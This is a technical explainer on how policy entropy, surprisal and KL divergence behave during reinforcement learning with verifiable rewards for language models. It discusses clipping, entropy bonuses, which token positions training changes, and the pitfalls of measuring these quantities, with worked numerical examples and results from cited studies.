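change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p × A)

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that tokens with high probability tend to have high advantages. The covariance is usually positive at the start of training because base models are right more often when they are confident. Cui and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as one choice. It stayed positive throughout and was larger when entropy fell faster. It was smaller on hard problems, where the policy's confidence predicts correctness less well.

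Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested the covariance formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 pairs, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. They calculated the predictions from the changes in logits between checkpoints, so the test confirms how logit changes alter entropy but doesn't show why training produced those changes.

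Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the negative advantages removed, entropy ended at 0.015, compared with 0.884 when they removed the positive advantages. They explain that likely tokens dominate the samples, so rewards mostly reinforce those tokens and penalties mostly push them down.

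That explanation fails for a single small update on fresh samples. If likely tokens are more often right, penalising wrong answers also lowers entropy, because unlikely tokens make up a larger share of wrong answers than of all samples. In the example above, penalising wrong answers accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The difference seen in experiments is large, so it probably comes from something the one-position calculation leaves out, possibly repeated updates on the same batch or the model's use of the same parameters in every context.

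### Does lower entropy mean higher accuracy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula described the relation between a policy's accuracy R and its average token entropy H over a run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Each model and task has its own fitted coefficients a and b. The 11 models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, and the tasks were mathematics and programming. The term exp(H) converts entropy into a number of equally likely choices, as perplexity does for surprisal. At low entropy, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the relation between accuracy and entropy is nearly a straight line. When entropy is zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

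For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9% on mathematics and 1.2% on programming. Three training algorithms also produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. They interpret the formula to mean that the policy gains reward by losing entropy, and stops improving when its entropy runs out.

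The fit alone doesn't show that accuracy rises because entropy falls. In an ordinary run, both change and then level off, so a smooth curve will connect them whether or not one causes the other. Cui and colleagues ran a better test by deliberately changing the entropy with KL-Cov, a method that penalises large updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. If the fitted relation still held, accuracy should have been lower, but Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks with KL-Cov, against 45.8% with ordinary GRPO. Cui and colleagues warn that the relation isn't universal, and report no relationship between performance and the entropy levels their methods produced.

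Jin and colleagues compared many more ways of training a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Final entropy varied about 60-fold, from 0.015 to 0.884, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. The most accurate run ended at an entropy of 0.187, and the second most accurate at 0.017. In another run, they kept entropy close to its level before training, and accuracy improved as much as in ordinary GRPO.

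Across benchmarks, they found that the correlation between entropy and performance could have either sign:

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

The correlation is strongest on programming, although the training data contained only mathematics. On IF-Eval, its sign depends on whether performance is measured by average accuracy or by pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. Based on these results, a fall in entropy alone is not enough to predict whether a given score rose.

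Jin and colleagues also compared the policy's average surprisal per token (its negative log-probability) on its own correct and incorrect answers. Before training, correct answers had clearly lower surprisal. After GRPO, surprisal was lower for both groups and the gap between them was narrower. An extra term that pushed entropy down strengthened this effect, and one that pushed entropy up weakened it. The paper calls the effect miscalibration, which usually means that a model's stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. The paper measured a narrower problem, which is that the policy's confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones.

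### How clipping affects entropy

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older algorithm from which GRPO takes its update rule. Both sample a batch of answers and may then make several updates on it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, so the algorithm keeps track of the ratio

r = probability of the token now / probability when the policy sampled it

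and maximises, for each token,

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A )

The clip function limits r to between two bounds, usually 0.8 and 1.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once r exceeds the upper bound, and a token with a negative advantage stops once r falls below the lower bound.

*DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale RLVR training, observes that the upper bound restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 0.999 without reaching the bound, which would be 1.08. For a token with probability 0.01, updates stop raising it once it reaches 0.012. Rewarding unlikely tokens raises entropy, so the upper bound cuts off many of the updates that would counteract the fall.

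*DAPO* proposes raising ε_high to 0.28 while leaving ε_low at 0.2, a change called clip-higher. The new limit for the unlikely token is 0.0128, a small increase that compounds over successive batches. If ten batches in a row each pushed the token to its limit, its probability would reach 0.062 under the old bound and 0.118 under the new one.

The lower bound, by contrast, keeps entropy up because it stops training from making unlikely tokens even less likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives the effects of both bounds. It also shows that the directions of these effects depend on pretrained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens, so they would not hold for every distribution.

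The final entropies in Jin and colleagues' experiments fit this account:

| Clipping | Final entropy | Average accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (both 0.2) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| ε_high raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| ε_low raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| ε_low cut to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Removing both clipping bounds left entropy higher than standard clipping did, so the upper bound had the stronger effect. Clip-higher produced thirty times the final entropy of standard clipping, with slightly lower accuracy.

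Clipping has an effect only if training makes more than one update per batch, because r is exactly 1 at the first update. Under standard clipping, Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With clip-higher, extra updates made entropy rise faster. More updates therefore amplify whichever trend the other settings produce.

### Entropy bonuses and automatic control

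A more direct way to keep entropy high is to add it to the objective, multiplied by a coefficient α. This term rewards only entropy, whereas the KL penalty also rewards text that the reference model is likely to produce.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested five values of the coefficient α on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down, sooner for larger values. In two other runs, they kept α at 0.001 and changed only the set of mathematics problems used for training. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other. Cui and colleagues found that 0.005 kept entropy stable in their setup, without improving accuracy, so a coefficient that keeps entropy stable in one setup may cause the model to break down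 in another.

He and colleagues' solution was to adjust α during training. They set a target entropy of 0.2, raised the coefficient when entropy was below the target, and lowered it and switched off the bonus when entropy was above. They tested this with four updates per batch, a setup that had lost entropy quickly and performed poorly without the control. With it, entropy was still unstable but no longer collapsed, and test performance improved. Because the two runs differed only in the entropy control, they are better evidence that very low entropy can hold training back than a comparison between unrelated runs would be.

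They also tried clip-higher on the same run. With ε_high at 0.25 or 0.265, entropy fell more slowly and test performance improved. At 0.28, the value *DAPO* recommends, entropy rose sharply and performance was poor. Jin and colleagues used 0.28 without this breakdown, so the safe range evidently depends on the model and the data.

STARE, a method from Luo and colleagues, reweights individual tokens that affect entropy. In each batch, it finds the tokens with the highest surprisal under the policy, separately for answers with positive and negative advantages. It gives extra weight to those in positive-advantage answers, since reinforcing them raises entropy. One version also reduces the weight of those in negative-advantage answers, since penalising them lowers entropy. The reweighting applies only when the batch's average entropy is below a target; otherwise, training is ordinary GRPO.

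Small weights are enough because a single token in a long answer usually has little bearing on whether the answer is correct. The large effects that raise and lower entropy therefore nearly cancel, leaving only a small tendency towards lower entropy. Luo and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the extra weight needed to reverse this tendency shrinks in proportion to the length of the answers. On 7-billion-parameter models they kept entropy within its target band for more than 5,000 steps, and across their experiments STARE scored 4 to 8% higher than *DAPO*'s method on two mathematics competitions. STARE also changes which tokens training reinforces most, so the higher scores may not be due to the entropy level.

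### What a falling curve establishes

When the entropy curve falls, the policy's next-token distribution has become more concentrated, averaged over the answers it samples for the training prompts. The effect on other prompts varies. Jin and colleagues measured the policy's entropy over the words of the prompts themselves and found that, after training on mathematics, it had fallen more for competition problems than for instruction-following prompts.

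A fall in entropy doesn't prove that the policy has learned anything. Park and colleagues analyse training with random rewards. The advantages are then unrelated to the tokens, so the covariance averages to zero and the reward alone neither raises nor lowers entropy. Clipping still affects entropy, and they report that entropy consistently drifts down in such runs in several model families.

Entropy may also fall because the policy gives fewer wrong answers. Yu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions in 12 trained models. Average token entropy was higher for the incorrect answers in every model, though in two the difference was within the margin of error. Suppose correct answers average 0.3 nats per token and incorrect ones 0.5. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.42 to 0.34, even though neither kind of answer has become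 more predictable. The same fall could occur if the policy had narrowed to one way of solving each problem. We can't tell from the average which of these happened, or which positions in the answers changed.

The final entropy is just as hard to interpret. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, entropy came close to zero early in training, yet the model finished with 71% on MATH500, compared with 36% for the base model. When Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000, the final entropy was 0.024 instead of 0.118, and average accuracy on mathematics was 45.1% instead of 44.1%.

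### What a rising curve may mean

Entropy can rise when training raises the probability of correct answers that the policy had been unlikely to give. In the three-token example, this happened when the two less likely tokens led to more correct answers than the most likely one. Entropy will also rise for a time when a policy learns a better but initially rare method, and may fall again once that method becomes its usual one. Researchers often call this exploration, and hope to encourage it by raising the upper clipping bound. However, higher token entropy doesn't guarantee more variety in the content of the answers, because their wording can vary while their content converges.

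A rise can also be the start of a breakdown, as in He and colleagues' runs with large entropy bonuses. The entropy curve may look much the same whether or not a run is breaking down, at least early on, so researchers also have to check rewards and test accuracy. Jin and colleagues' run without positive advantages had a milder version of the problem, with the highest final entropy of all their runs and one of the lowest average accuracies on mathematics.

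In runs that control entropy automatically, the controller alone may cause a rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language-model agents, describes a run that used Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks updates to a few high-covariance tokens. Entropy oscillated and then settled into a band that declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64. With different thresholds, the policy might have learned much the same things with a very different entropy curve.

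## Where in a response does the change occur, and what does an average hide?

Suppose a policy writes 1,000-token answers with ten decision points, where it chooses between approaches to a problem. Entropy is 1.5 nats at each decision point and 0.1 nats at the other 990 positions, where the policy is mostly completing words and formulas. The mean entropy is 0.114 nats. If training reduces the entropy at the decision points to 0.1 nats, the mean falls only to 0.100 nats, which would be easy to overlook on a training plot.

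However, the responses lose almost all of their variety. Entropies at successive positions add up, and the exponential of the total gives the effective number of equally likely paths. Training cuts the number of paths through the ten decision points from e^(10 × 1.5), or about 3.3 million, to e^(10 × 0.1), or about 3.

A much less serious change could lower the mean by the same amount:

| | Entropy at each decision point | Entropy at each other position | Mean | Paths through the decision points |
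|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 3.3 million |
| Decision points narrow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 3 |
| Other positions narrow | 1.5 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 3.3 million |

In both cases, the entropy of the whole answer falls from 114 to 100 nats, so the mean accurately reflects the amount lost. But it doesn't show whether the policy has lost approaches or only alternative wordings.

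Entropy in real answers is similarly uneven. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which tend to begin a new step or change direction. The tokens with the lowest average entropy were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

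### Most positions barely change

To find where training changes a model, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions of it. One used DAPO, with clip-higher and no KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter constraints. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. That model and the base model each computed a next-token distribution at every position in those answers.

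The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. For distributions p and q with average m,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For a toy policy that sharpens from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), it is 0.054 nats.

The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO had no KL penalty, so most positions can stay almost unchanged without one.

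These figures depend somewhat on how Meng and colleagues calculated them. To match their sampling settings, they kept only the most likely tokens that together reached 70% of the probability. This cut-off can hide a change. If the top token's probability in a two-token choice rises from 0.75 to 0.99, the entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.056, but the divergence is zero because both models keep only that token. The cut-off can also exaggerate a change, as it does for the toy policy, where it raises the divergence from 0.054 to 0.152. It doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the divergence was still near zero at the vast majority of positions when they repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions.

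Average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual responses varied a lot, and isolated large changes could occur anywhere.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. Divergence was again highest near the start but stayed elevated throughout the response. The training examples contained reasoning by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so some of the difference may come from learning that model's style. Still, the result shows that fine-tuning doesn't always leave most positions unchanged.

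### How much do the changed tokens matter?

Meng and colleagues tested this by swapping tokens between the models. In one setup, the base model wrote an answer while the program computed both models' distributions at every step. Whenever their divergence exceeded a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.1 depending on the test, the program drew the next token from the trained model and then let the base model continue. They also reversed the roles, so that the trained model wrote most of the answer and the base model supplied the tokens at positions of high divergence.

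The table gives the number of swaps needed to roughly match the other model's accuracy, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

| Problems | Training method | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
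| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 tokens from SimpleRL scored slightly higher than SimpleRL. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

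The program swapped tokens wherever the two models clearly disagreed, but the small disagreements that remain can add up over a long answer. Meng and colleagues prove that if the program uses a KL threshold, the mixture's KL divergence from the trained model is at most the threshold times the expected number of unswapped positions. A threshold of 0.03 and 900 unswapped positions would give a bound of 27 nats, which is far too loose to guarantee similar answers, so only the experiment shows that the mixture performs like the trained model.

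Accuracy changed gradually as the permitted number of swaps increased, and even the first few had a measurable effect. Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader but led to different reasoning later. An average over hundreds or thousands of tokens gives these few tokens very little weight. But they are hard to identify in advance, because the program needed the trained model's distribution at every step to find them.

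### Does training change only uncertain positions?

If training acted only where the base model was uncertain, the base model's entropy alone would be enough to find the important positions. Several results support this idea. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO, had the trained model write a set of answers, and compared which positions had the highest entropy under each checkpoint. The top fifth of positions overlapped by about 87% between the base and final models, and entropy increased most where it had already been high.

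Wang and colleagues also trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when it trained on every token. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were almost the same, at 54.2% and 53.7%. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. Reinforcing a token that already has a probability close to 1 produces almost no gradient, which can explain why dropping the confident tokens did no harm, but not why it improved the larger model.

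*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports the strongest correlation. The base model, Qwen3-14B, continued 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, always choosing its most likely token. The base model and an RLVR-trained version then scored this text. The absolute change in a token's log-probability had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95 with the base model's entropy at that position. The 5% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 49.9% of the total change, and the top half for 99.8%.

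Some of this correlation follows from how probabilities work. Suppose training lowers the logit of the most likely token by 0.5 at two positions. If the token had a probability of 0.4, its log-probability falls by 0.33. If it had a probability of 0.999, its log-probability falls by only 0.00065, about 500 times less. The same logit change at every position would therefore change log-probabilities much more at uncertain positions. Verma's result shows where the output probabilities changed, but not that training targeted those positions. It also covers only the first 64 tokens of each response, and Meng and colleagues found the largest average changes in the opening.

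Meng and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. The base model had been confident at most of the positions that barely changed. But under DAPO, the positions with a divergence above 0.1 included many where it had been confident as well as many where it had been uncertain. Under SimpleRL, large changes were more concentrated where the base model had been uncertain. The upper clipping bound seems to be part of the reason, since raising it from 0.2 to 0.28 in DAPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model increased the share of large changes at confident positions.

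Some of the disagreement may also arise because Verma used text from the base model, while Meng and colleagues used text from the trained model. In contexts that usually arise only in the trained model's text, the base model may confidently predict a different continuation.

When the DAPO model overrode a confident prediction by the base model, it seldom chose a token to which the base model gave a very low probability. At high-divergence positions, the DAPO model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Only about 5% of these most probable tokens had a base probability below 0.01.

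The choice of token can also matter at positions where the model is confident. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first word of a response, such as "First", "Let" or "To". On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most likely only 0.000013. Forcing the model to begin with the twentieth lowered accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%. Responses with different openings varied more in meaning than ordinary samples, even after Kim and No removed the opening token before comparing them, so the rest of the answer had changed too.

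GRPO training made the most likely opening even more likely. A researcher who tracked only the tokens with the highest entropy could miss this, because a decision point leaves that group once the policy puts nearly all its probability on one option. In the example above, the ten decision points have the same entropy as every other token by the end of training.

### Solutions lost before the first calculation

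For most tasks, nobody can list every valid answer, so it is hard to tell which ones a policy has stopped giving. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) avoided this problem by using Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can find all the solutions, and Zhou and Li grouped these by their first number and operation. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, one group contains every solution that starts with "4 ×".

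They drew 320 answers per problem from checkpoints of two models, one trained with PPO and the other with GRPO.

| Run | Checkpoint | Accuracy of one attempt | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | Step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | Step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

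Both models became more accurate but found fewer of the possible solutions. The PPO model found fewer partly because it had stopped solving some problems altogether, but even on the 58 problems it solved at both checkpoints, the share of solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

To locate the loss, Zhou and Li had an early and a late checkpoint score the same valid, program-written solutions. In the PPO run, surprisal on these held-out solutions rose by 4.50 nats per token up to the first arithmetic operator and by 0.28 afterwards. In the GRPO run, the increases were 8.08 and 0.71 nats. A changed style of opening could explain part of the increase near the start, but the largest change in the PPO run was on the first number, which helps determine the group of solutions.

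The late models could still complete many of the solutions they rarely began. Zhou and Li measured how often the late PPO model produced a valid solution from particular groups of solutions. Without help it did so 1.8% of the time, because it usually began differently. When they supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate rose to 21.2%. At step 50, the same kind of opening had led to a valid solution 11.3% of the time, so the policy had become better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

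The clearest case was 28 groups of solutions that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening of a solution, the step-275 model completed it with one from the right group 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model (47.5%). A researcher who sampled only complete answers might have concluded that the model had forgotten how to solve problems this way.

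Countdown solutions have only 6 to 10 tokens after the opening, so the first choice matters more than usual. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each answer as a substitute for the solution groups. The entropy of this choice across samples fell from 1.063 nats in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.744 in its SimpleRL version. On one GSM8K problem, 10 of the base model's 59 correct answers worked backwards from the final number, and none of the SimpleRL model's 64 answers did. In longer solutions, later steps as well as the opening can limit what the policy completes.

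RLVR doesn't always narrow the opening of a response this much. In the Olmo 3 models, first-calculation entropy fell from 1.189 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.137 after DPO and RLVR, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3%.

The number of changed positions is also a poor measure of how much variety a model has lost. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several worked solutions per Countdown problem. The resulting model had lower single-attempt accuracy than the late GRPO model (33.3% against 42.9%), but it found 70.9% of the possible solutions, compared with 26.8% for the GRPO model. Meng and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning changes far more positions than RLVR. The two studies used different models and data, but together they suggest that a few changes at the start of a response can eliminate more solutions than many changes spread through it.

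### Quantiles and position profiles

The mean can even move in the opposite direction from the highest entropies. In the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers RLVR training of a model that reasons about images and text, mean entropy fell steadily between steps 140 and 220 while tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more common. The report gives no unit, but an entropy of 6.8 is equivalent to a choice among about 900 equally likely tokens if measured in nats, or about 110 if measured in bits.

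Mean entropy can fall while the number of extremely high-entropy tokens rises, because those tokens are so rare. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an entropy of 7 nats and the rest have 0.30. The mean is 0.307. If the number of extreme tokens rises to three and the others fall to 0.25, the mean drops to 0.270. A plot of the mean would show the policy becoming more certain, but not that it had become extremely uncertain at two more tokens in every 1,000.

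The developers suggest the extreme tokens may reflect exploration or difficult problems. Like a rising mean, they could also be an early sign of a breakdown. Only reading the text around them would show which explanation is right, and a researcher who saw only the mean would have no reason to read it.

A better plot would therefore include quantiles of token entropy, such as the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the share of tokens above a fixed threshold. The choice of quantile matters because, in the example of ten decision points among 1,000 tokens, the median and the 95th percentile stay at 0.1 after training, while the average of the top 1% falls from 1.5 to 0.1. These statistics add almost no computation, because the training program already has every token's entropy before it takes the mean.

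Unlike quantiles, a position profile shows where in an answer a change occurred. It averages entropy separately at the first token, up to the first calculation, through the middle and near the end. Landmarks such as the first calculation are safer than percentages of the answer's length, since the first 5% covers 10 tokens in a 200-token answer and 100 tokens in a 2,000-token one.

Some developers track entropy at particular words instead. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* found that entropy at tokens such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" correlated strongly with accuracy on MMMU, a test with questions about images, and the developers used that entropy to choose between checkpoints. This illustrates how entropy at a few chosen positions can be useful when the overall mean is not, though the evidence comes from training a single model and the correlation may not hold elsewhere.

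A profile also depends on whose text the researcher measures. If each checkpoint writes its own answers, the positions being compared contain different words. Wang and colleagues avoided this by scoring the same set of answers, written by their final model, with every checkpoint. But those answers mostly use approaches that survived training, so samples from the reference model, or program-written solutions like those for Countdown, are better for detecting approaches the model abandoned.

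## What can move these numbers when the model has not drifted?

A different temperature, prompt or scoring program can change surprisal, entropy and estimated KL even when a model's weights stay the same. Some of these changes are as large as those researchers attribute to training, so a comparison between two checkpoints or two papers means little unless the settings match.

### Temperature and top-p

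Sampling from the toy distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at temperature 0.5 but scoring at temperature 1 lowers the average surprisal from 1.030 to 0.911 nats without any training. Training lowered reference surprisal to 0.816 nats in the sharpening example, so the temperature setting alone produces more than half that drop. Temperature changes entropy so reliably that Yue and colleagues used it to match a trained model's entropy to its base model's before comparing them.

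Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.75, the toy distribution loses its third token and becomes (0.625, 0.375). The samples' average surprisal is then 0.885 under the original probabilities and 0.662 under the rescaled ones.

Inference software may return either kind of probability. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) advises reporting the distribution from which the program drew the token, because the training update depends on it. To measure drift, however, a researcher has to score both models in the same way. Suppose the policy's probabilities come from after the top-p step and the reference model's from before it. Rescaling divided each remaining probability by 0.8, so two identical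 models will appear to have a KL divergence of −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats per token, which is more than the real KL of 0.203 in the sharpening example.

Truncating both models' distributions can also make the log-ratio infinite, which happens when the policy keeps a token that the reference model has dropped. This is one reason *Sparse but Critical* used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite. Its divergences come from truncated distributions and its entropies from full ones, so the two sets of figures describe slightly different distributions.

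### Length and copied text

Suppose a model writes 100-token answers at an average of 0.5 nats per token, and a developer adds "repeat the question before answering" to the prompt. Each response now begins with 100 copied tokens, which the model predicts almost perfectly, at 0.01 nats each. The answer that follows still averages 0.5 nats per token, so the average over the whole response falls to 0.255 nats per token, while the total rises from 50 to 51 nats.

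Totals have the opposite weakness, since they grow with length. Reporting the total, the number of tokens and the average lets readers check for both problems.

How entropy is averaged also matters when response lengths change during training. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens at 0.2 nats each, and the other half have 900 tokens at 0.6 nats each. Pooling all the tokens gives an average of 0.56, while averaging within each response first gives 0.40. If the short responses then grow to 900 tokens at the same 0.2 nats each, the pooled average falls by 29% to 0.40, while the per-response average doesn't change.

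The training loss may weight tokens differently from the plot. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that averages within each response first, whereas a pooled entropy curve from such a run weights every token equally.

### Prompts, templates and stop tokens

Chat models receive prompts inside a template, a fixed set of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while base models usually receive plain text. When a base model is compared with its chat version, the prompt format therefore often differs too.

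The prompt format can change the result. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the supervised model collapsed on conversational prompts. Conjecture's researchers also requested random numbers in a Python session and in a shell command. Across all the formats, they found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones.

Stop tokens can have a large effect on average reference surprisal, especially in short answers. A chat model ends its answer with a special marker that the base model may never have seen in training. Suppose the base model gives this marker a probability of one in a million, which is a surprisal of 13.8 nats, and the other tokens average 0.5 nats. The marker then raises the average to 0.77 in a 50-token answer, but only to 0.51 in a 1,000-token answer. If training made answers shorter, the average would therefore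 rise even if the surprisal of the other tokens stayed the same. It is safer to leave template markers and stop tokens out of the average, or to report them separately.

A change in the mix of tasks can also move the average. If a model averages 0.2 nats per token on mathematics and 1.5 on stories, moving from equal numbers of tokens to 80% mathematics lowers the overall average from 0.85 to 0.46. The mix in training batches can change without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues point out that some systems filter responses by reward or postpone long ones, so the contents of a batch depend on how well the policy is doing. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of evaluation prompts avoids this problem.

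### Different tokenisers

Two models that predict a passage equally well can have different average surprisals per token if their tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) divide it differently. For example, two models might both assign a total surprisal of 500 nats to a 1,000-byte passage. If one tokeniser splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the averages are 2.5 and 2.0 nats per token.

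*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) avoids this by dividing by the number of bytes, which gives 0.5 nats per byte for both models here. Bytes are still an imperfect unit for comparing different texts. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so a policy that starts switching between languages changes the denominator as well as the text.

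Even with a single tokeniser, surprisal and entropy can change if a program saves a response as text and tokenises it again later. The policy might have written "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the tokeniser turns the saved word into one. The scoring model then evaluates a token that the policy never chose. Li and colleagues recommend passing on the original token IDs, which prevents this.

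### When only some probabilities are available

Many companies offer their models only through an API, and some APIs return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, so a researcher can then calculate only a range of possible values for it.

Suppose an API returns only the five highest token probabilities: 0.6, 0.2, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. They contribute 1.06 nats to the entropy and leave a probability of 0.05 unaccounted for. Entropy is highest, at 1.78 nats, if that 0.05 is spread evenly over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary. It is lowest, at 1.26 nats, if the 0.05 belongs to as few tokens as possible, given that no unlisted token can have a probability above 0.02. The difference of 0.52 nats is larger than the fall in entropy in the sharpening example. Conjecture's researchers faced this problem with OpenAI's models, and drew bars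 on their plots up to the highest possible entropy.

If the API samples at temperature 1 without truncation and returns the probability of each token it picks, averaging the surprisal of many sampled tokens is a better way to estimate the entropy, and it doesn't require the probabilities of the other tokens.

Researchers who have a model's weights may also lack the full distributions, because storing 100,000 two-byte probabilities at every position of a 1,000-token answer takes 200 megabytes.

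### Estimating KL from samples

Training programs often keep only the log-probability of each sampled token and estimate KL from those. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of doing this. For a token x that the policy sampled, let r = ref(x)/π(x). The estimators are

k₁ = −ln r

k₂ = ½ (ln r)²

k₃ = (r − 1) − ln r

The simple estimator, k₁, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. Its average is correct, but it is negative for every token to which the reference model gives a higher probability than the policy does, so individual values vary widely. The squared estimator, k₂, is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly wrong. The low-variance estimator, k₃, adds r − 1 to k₁. This doesn't change the expected value, because r averages 1 over the policy's own samples. It also makes every value non-negative, because ln r never exceeds r −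 1.

The sharpening example shows how they differ:

| Token | Policy's probability | r | k₁ | k₂ | k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average | | | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.203 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.551 | 0.187 | 0.332 |

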